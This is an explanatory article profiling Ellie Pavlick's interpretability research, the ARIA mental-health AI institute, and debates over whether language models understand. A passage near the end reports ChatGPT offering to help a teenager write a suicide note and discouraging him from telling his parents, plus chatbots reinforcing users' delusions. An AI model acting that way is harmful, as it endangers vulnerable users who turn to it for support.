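### The vector that finds capital cities

Pavlick's lab also studies how models arrive at their answers. In a causal intervention, researchers change part of a model's internal computation and measure how the output changes. Unlike probing, this can show whether the model uses the information it contains. Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that she would start to call an internal structure "meaning" only if it played a causal role in the model's behavior.

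Her main example concerns capital cities. A model could store "Paris" for France and "Warsaw" for Poland as unrelated facts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something more systematic. Their title refers to word2vec, an older system whose word vectors allow a kind of arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen." In each layer of a modern language model, a component called a feedforward network adds a new vector to a word's existing one. For capitals, a key part of the process reduces to adding the same vector, here called c, whatever the country:

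h(Poland) + c ≈ h(Warsaw)

h(China) + c ≈ h(Beijing)

Here h is the model's internal vector for a word. Adding the vector c while the model processes a question about France makes it retrieve "Paris," and adding the same c for Poland makes it retrieve "Warsaw." The vector therefore acts as a general instruction to find the capital. Since c is the same each time, it can't contain the cities' names, so the link between Poland and Warsaw must lie in how the model arranges its other vectors.

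Merullo and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and found similar additions for changing words to uppercase and verbs to the past tense. The mechanism applies only to things a model learned in training. When the answer is in the prompt, the model finds it another way.

These relations are very simple, with one correct answer each, and the paper claims only that models "sometimes" work like this. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), by other researchers, argues that word2vec-style arithmetic on meanings works well only after isolating the part of the vector that carries meaning. A model's vector for "boat" also carries information unrelated to boats, such as the word's first letter and its rhyme with "coat."

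In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the capital. A model could answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from its training. How often it gave each answer depended strongly on how common the country and the city were in the training text. The researchers then looked for attention heads (components that move information between words) that favored one of the answers. By strengthening or weakening one head, they could make the model give the answer from the prompt 88% of the time.

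This shows that the head can control the choice, but not that it alone determines the choice when researchers don't intervene, or that the model in any sense believes the false statement.

Interventions can also repair errors. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues, including Pavlick, studied why models answer the same factual question differently in different languages. The models tended to look up the fact through a mechanism centered on English and then translate the answer into the language of the question. They failed when they didn't use that mechanism enough or when they mistranslated the answer. Adding two corrective vectors raised accuracy by more than 35 percent in the models' weakest language.

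### Two kinds of learning in one network

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Training slowly changes a network's weights in response to its errors. A trained model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

Psychologists have described a similar division in people, between inferring rules quickly and learning slowly by trial and error. People learn categories that follow a simple rule better when related examples come in blocks, but learn categories without one better when the examples are mixed. Some theories explain this with two separate systems in the mind, but Russin and colleagues tested whether one network could produce both effects.

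Their main task came from an earlier human study, in which people learned where colored animals belong on a five-by-five grid. Color sets one coordinate and animal the other, so someone who knows the column for "blue" and the row for "alligator" can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. In the group that saw the examples in blocks, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 in the group that saw them mixed.

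Russin and colleagues first trained a network on this task alone. When the nine examples were mixed, it learned them but could not place the other 16 animals. When the examples came in blocks, it forgot the first block while learning the second. The researchers then trained a network on many similar tasks, so that it learned to learn from examples in its input. This network placed new combinations almost perfectly and did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

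They also turned the grid by 45 degrees, so that color and animal each affected both coordinates and no simple rule worked. In-context learning failed, the network made more errors, and the errors changed its weights. As a result, it did better with mixed examples. The original human study did not include this version, so the prediction that people would do the same remains untested.

The same interaction produces a trade-off between flexibility and memory. When the researchers randomly blocked the network's access to some earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it retained the answers better once the examples were gone. Frank has studied the same paradox in people, and he says in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors cue the brain to update long-term memory.

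The network's better performance with blocks is weaker evidence because the researchers had trained it on blocked examples. They also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which nobody had trained for this task. Both placed new combinations well, did better with blocks and did poorly on the turned grid. These results make it less likely that the effect comes only from the special training, though they don't explain why the language models do better with blocks. The study shows that one network can reproduce the human pattern without two separate systems, but the brain might still produce it in another way. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, an outside study from December 2025, also compares how people and networks learn.

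Learning from a few examples is often taken as a sign of abstract reasoning, and critics have cited language models' poor scores on unfamiliar puzzles as evidence that they lack it. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025), Yun, Sun and Pavlick repeated some of these experiments and also got poor scores. But when they adjusted only a small set of parameters that encode the input, the scores became nearly perfect. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in how the input is encoded, with the rest of the model already able to do most of what the puzzles require. However, the improvement didn't necessarily carry over to other sets of puzzles, which is a problem if "abstract" means not tied to one kind of material. Yun and colleagues left open whether the models are abstract reasoners, and asked what the term should mean and why it matters.

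## AI safety work, the ARIA institute and public statements

Pavlick's lab edits the internals of models mainly to find out how they work, but the same tools might also make models safer. In 2024 she won a DARPA Young Faculty Award to apply the tools to safety. The award gives early-career academics funding, mentoring, and contacts in industry and the Defense Department.

In Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick Receives DARPA’s Young Faculty Award For Work On Interpretability*, Pavlick argued that researchers understand language models poorly, so even models with "guardrails" behave unpredictably. Most methods for controlling a model treat it as a black box and change only its behavior. Pavlick proposed inspecting and editing the numerical parameters that produce the behavior. An auditor could then look for a faulty procedure inside the model instead of waiting for a bad answer. In a 2025 interview,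 Masters of Scale's *Can AI be the new frontier for mental health support?*, she described the current way of placing guardrails as "guessing and checking."

Her lab has shown that such edits can work in simple cases, for example by adjusting one attention head to control whether a model takes a country's capital from the prompt or from memory. It is much less clear what an auditor should look for in a conversation with someone in distress, which, unlike a question about a capital, has no single right answer.

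### The ARIA institute

On July 29, 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that Brown would lead ARIA with a five-year, $20 million grant. ARIA was one of five AI institutes in a $100 million round that NSF funded with Capital One and Intel. NSF linked the round to the White House's AI Action Plan, but Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute* that her team had applied "years ago, long before the administration change." NSF took a long time to respond to the application.

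Pavlick's co-director is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House. Lisa Marsch leads the work on mental and behavioral health, according to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, and the grant runs from October 2025 to September 2030. The partners are Colby College, Dartmouth, New York University, Carnegie Mellon, the University of New Mexico, UC Berkeley, UC San Diego, the Santa Fe Institute, and Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York.

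Brown University also lists Google among ARIA's collaborators. Google makes chatbots and employs Pavlick, so the institute has ties to a company whose products it may need to judge.

Pavlick told Masters of Scale that the group began the project by listing the hardest things people were trying to do with AI, and took mental health off the list because mistakes would be so dangerous. They put it back because people were already using chatbots as therapists, and nobody could reliably tell the good products from the bad ones. Brown CS's *Toward Responsible AI In Mental Health* (2026) cites some estimates that half of college students have turned to chatbots for support. More than one in five Americans has a mood, anxiety or substance use disorder, and cost, distance and stigma keep many of them from getting treatment.

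Pavlick was skeptical at first. Physicians and others who had worked on mental health technology made her more optimistic. Basic researchers who had never thought about mental health were the most frightened.

The grant covers topics ranging from how models learn cause and effect to what it means for an assistant to be "aligned" with its user. Dartmouth leads the work on devices and wearable sensors, according to Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025). Melanie Moses, a computer scientist, and Sonia Gipson Rankin, a law professor, lead New Mexico's part, according to the University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute* (2025). There is also a program to train schoolteachers to teach about AI.

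The team held its launch in Providence on November 20 and 21, 2025. Brown University (2025) reported Pavlick as saying that there were probably 40 themes they could choose and that they wanted about five. They discussed, among other ideas, a Consumer Reports-style measure of how trustworthy mental health systems are.

By November 2026, ARIA's *Advancing AI that improves human wellbeing* listed four themes. In one, called "Crash Test Dummies," researchers plan to build realistic simulators of human behavior and test AI systems on them before real people use the systems. The other three cover AI with "world models" for social and physical reasoning, how trust develops between a person and an assistant, and involving patients, clinicians and policymakers in the design.

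### A survey on whose work it is

ARIA's grant and Google also funded a small survey that Pavlick co-authored, reported in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked people to describe two things they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Of the 117 people who started it in August 2026, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished.

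People felt that work was theirs when they had led it, made the decisions or rewritten the result, but not when they had only approved what the AI suggested. One respondent had reviewed everything and been "in the loop," but said "I wasn't in charge." Others didn't feel ownership of emails that sounded nothing like them, or of code that they couldn't understand and expected would annoy them when it broke.

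Needing the AI did not make people feel less ownership. When asked about the task they felt they owned, 42% were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw, and AI let them produce the pictures they had imagined. The disowned tasks were more often chores such as routine emails and formatting. Some people were proud of their work but reluctant to say they had used AI, because they expected others to give them no credit.

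The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and social media, so most were highly educated, heavy users of AI. Respondents also chose which tasks to describe. People may take the lead on tasks they already care about, so leading the work may not be what makes it feel like theirs.

Wei and colleagues, whose survey isn't about therapy, argue that research on AI and well-being has concentrated on crises, and that a slow loss of purpose could matter just as much. In 2023, the host of Brain Inspired's *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick* raised a related worry, asking Pavlick whether language models would make people dumb. She was relaxed about it, and expected people to hand over routine reports and keep the work they were passionate about. The survey results fit that prediction, at least for people who like using AI.

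### What should be built

Pavlick said in Brown's announcement of ARIA that being able to build a system doesn't mean it should exist, since some systems will do more harm than good. Part of the institute's job is to identify those systems.

Her most specific doubt is about using one general chatbot for everything. The same product now formats spreadsheets, helps students cheat on homework and counsels people in distress, and she told Masters of Scale she would bet against this being the technology's final form. Alternatives include a system that uses smartwatch data to nudge people toward their goals and an AI-assisted journal. She was also unwilling to condemn AI companions outright. She said talking to one might help the way writing a diary does, or might do harm by replacing other things.

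She spoke alongside Soraya Darabi, an investor in a company that offers mental health support through an app. Darabi argued that headlines about suicides don't represent the many people these products will help, and compared today's fears to the old panic over video games. Pavlick agreed that some panics turn out to be unfounded, but said people may not have worried enough about social media.

The most serious worry is that a chatbot can make a crisis worse. Brown Alumni Magazine describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His father discovered that ChatGPT had offered to help his son write a note and discouraged him from talking to his parents. The family sued that August. Later in 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or breakdowns.

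The University of Michigan's *AI and mental health* says researchers also describe "delusional spirals," in which a chatbot strengthens a user's delusions with each reply. It cites figures that OpenAI released in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Some 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that referred to suicidal plans or intentions. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harms or helps.

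Privacy is another concern. The reading list for *mental health chatbots and the future of care*, from ARIA partner Data & Society, includes an article from The Verge that calls AI therapy a surveillance machine. The concern is greater for a smartwatch that monitors its owner's body and behavior. When Pavlick described that idea, she raised both privacy and the question of when a therapist should be involved.

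Julia Netter, who studies the ethics of technology at Brown and is not part of ARIA, told The Brown Daily Herald that the institute has "the right approach" because it includes people who know about mental health. But she warned that the institute would reach people when they are very vulnerable, so anything it produces should be well tested.

ARIA's team wants to develop safeguards soon against replies that reinforce delusions or add to someone's distress, while longer-term research deals with the causes. Michael Frank, a team member, says the aim is to assist therapists, not replace them.

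Testing is the difficult part. Pavlick thinks AI got good at writing code because it is fairly easy to check whether code is correct, and there is no such check for therapy. She therefore wants a wide group of people to decide what success means, including some who think AI has no place in mental health care. That seems right, but it will be slow. Companies don't have to wait for the result, and ARIA has no power to keep a product off the market, though it can publish evidence and standards.

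### "Understanding" and "just math"

On March 5, 2023, Pavlick demonstrated ChatGPT on the television program *60 Minutes*. With Lesley Stahl sitting beside her, she asked it who Stahl was. According to CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, it answered that Stahl had worked for NBC for 20 years, when she had actually worked for CBS. Pavlick explained that the model didn't really understand that this was wrong, because NBC and CBS were much the same thing to it.

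That is the everyday use of "understand," but in longer interviews she says the word is too vague for science. She told Quanta Magazine in May 2025 that she expects "understanding" and "knowing" to break up into many smaller ideas, each precise enough to test. One might be making correct predictions, and another behaving consistently across situations. Part of what people mean by "really understand" might just be "be human," a requirement no model will ever meet.

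She therefore refuses to say whether models think, and asks why the answer matters. A model may understand well enough for a practical purpose, but probably not for someone asking a deeper, existential question.

She is more definite in rejecting the argument that language models can't think because they are "just math." Scientists who study the human mind generally assume that some mathematical model could describe it too, so the argument would also count against human thought. This reply doesn't show that models do think. Pavlick believes that minds are computational, but she admits that she has no evidence for this and calls the belief a personality trait. She also accepts that digital computers might be the wrong medium for intelligence.

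### Parrots and an octopus

The best-known dismissal of language models is that they are "stochastic parrots," which string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors established the term in 2021. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes her debate with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck over whether the description is right.

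Bender had already made the philosophical case in 2020 with Alexander Koller, in what Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, calls the octopus paper. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of things speakers intend to communicate, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intention. Understanding someone means working out their intention from the expression they use. Text contains expressions but not intentions, so on this view a model trained only on text can't learn to match them.

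In the octopus thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

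Pavlick told Quanta Magazine in April 2024 that calling AI a complete sham is "a bit of a disservice." She agrees that people credit models with too much intelligence, and thinks fear of this drives the impulse to dismiss them. Her own early work showed that models had achieved some impressive scores by using shortcuts. But she thinks researchers have found something new, and that fear of exaggerating it is a bad reason not to study it.

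Pavlick told Brain Inspired that whether a model trained only on text can learn meaning depends on which of philosophers' many definitions of meaning is used. When she started at Brown, she was sure that models needed contact with the physical world, but by 2023 she was unsure.

One argument that influenced her is that people learn most of their concepts by being told about them. Someone who has never been to Greece or seen a picture of it can still have the concept of Greece. Bender and Koller could reply that this person already knows from experience what land and sea are, and a text-only model doesn't. Pavlick also suggests that a model could be grounded after it has learned from text, which is the idea behind her color experiment.

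Her lab also tried the reverse, training a model without any language to predict where moving objects in a simulated 3D world would go next. The model learned, imperfectly, to tell some kinds of events apart, such as rolling, sliding and falling. In a separate study, models trained only on images didn't distinguish rabbits from squirrels, while models that also had language did. So models may learn some concepts from experience and some of the distinctions between them from language.

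None of this refutes Bender and Koller under their own definition of meaning, because structure inside a model is not a speaker's intention. But they also used the octopus story to predict how models would behave, and that prediction has held up badly, since current models can give useful advice about situations they have never seen described. But most current models also learn from images and human feedback, so their abilities no longer show what a model can learn from text alone.

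The dispute continues in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which argues against the label using tasks that resemble invented languages. The two sides have still worked together, and Koller is a co-author of Pavlick's 2025 study of optimization problems disguised as everyday ones.

### The press release and the lab

In its announcement of ARIA, Brown says that language models work by predicting words and that, unlike humans, they "don't have a mental model of the world" and don't understand cause and effect. The university was not quoting Pavlick, ARIA's director, who takes a less firm position.

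Her lab's results don't directly contradict it. A vector that retrieves capital cities, or a set of color names in the right relation to each other, is organized knowledge about the world, but it isn't a model of how one event causes another or how a reply will affect a frightened person. In the announcement, Pavlick says an assistant for people in distress needs a deep causal understanding of the world and of its own effect on it, and that ARIA will study how to provide that understanding.

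But the release goes further than the evidence when it says flatly that language models have no model of the world. Predicting words doesn't show what a model represents in order to predict them, which is the question Pavlick's lab studies. She also tells interviewers to avoid yes-or-no answers of this kind.

Some of her remarks about what models can't do are out of date as of late 2026. In May 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that she had tried using them to write the minutes of a faculty meeting and to sort some data, and that they weren't good enough. That was a fair report of her experience with the models of the time.

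### Why not just ask the model?

Pavlick explained in the same interview why asking a model why it gave an answer is unreliable. Training rewards the model for producing words that are likely to follow such a question, and nothing in training ties those words to what happened inside the model. People can't describe the workings of their own brains either, though for different reasons.

When Pavlick's lab compared models' explanations with their behavior, she was surprised by how well the two matched, and she didn't know why they did. Not knowing why is a practical problem for ARIA, because she wants a mental health assistant to be open about why it makes its recommendations. People could put too much trust in explanations that are usually right but aren't guaranteed to reflect the real reasons.

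### The pace of deployment

Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that the technology itself hadn't surprised her much, but the speed of its release had, which she attributed to economics. She expected a few "oh crap" moments that people could have avoided. She said that AI products that seem different largely share the same underlying technology, so a single flaw or attack could affect many systems at once. She acknowledged that much of the world's software also depends on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, without disaster, but programmers understand Linux far better than anyone understands a language model.

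Her other example was scams. Once people can't tell whether a person wrote something, they may start to doubt everything, and she had noticed herself doubting news stories and images from outside mainstream media.

In 2023 Pavlick guessed that researchers would need five to ten years to understand deeply how language models work, though she admitted she had made the number up. By that guess, they would not reach this understanding until long after companies put the models into general use.

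Even so, she calls herself extremely optimistic and told Quanta Magazine that the potential value of these systems far outweighs their downsides. Later in 2025, however, she told Masters of Scale that society still had a "narrow window" to choose how to do this well, and that she could imagine quickly losing her optimism if it closed.
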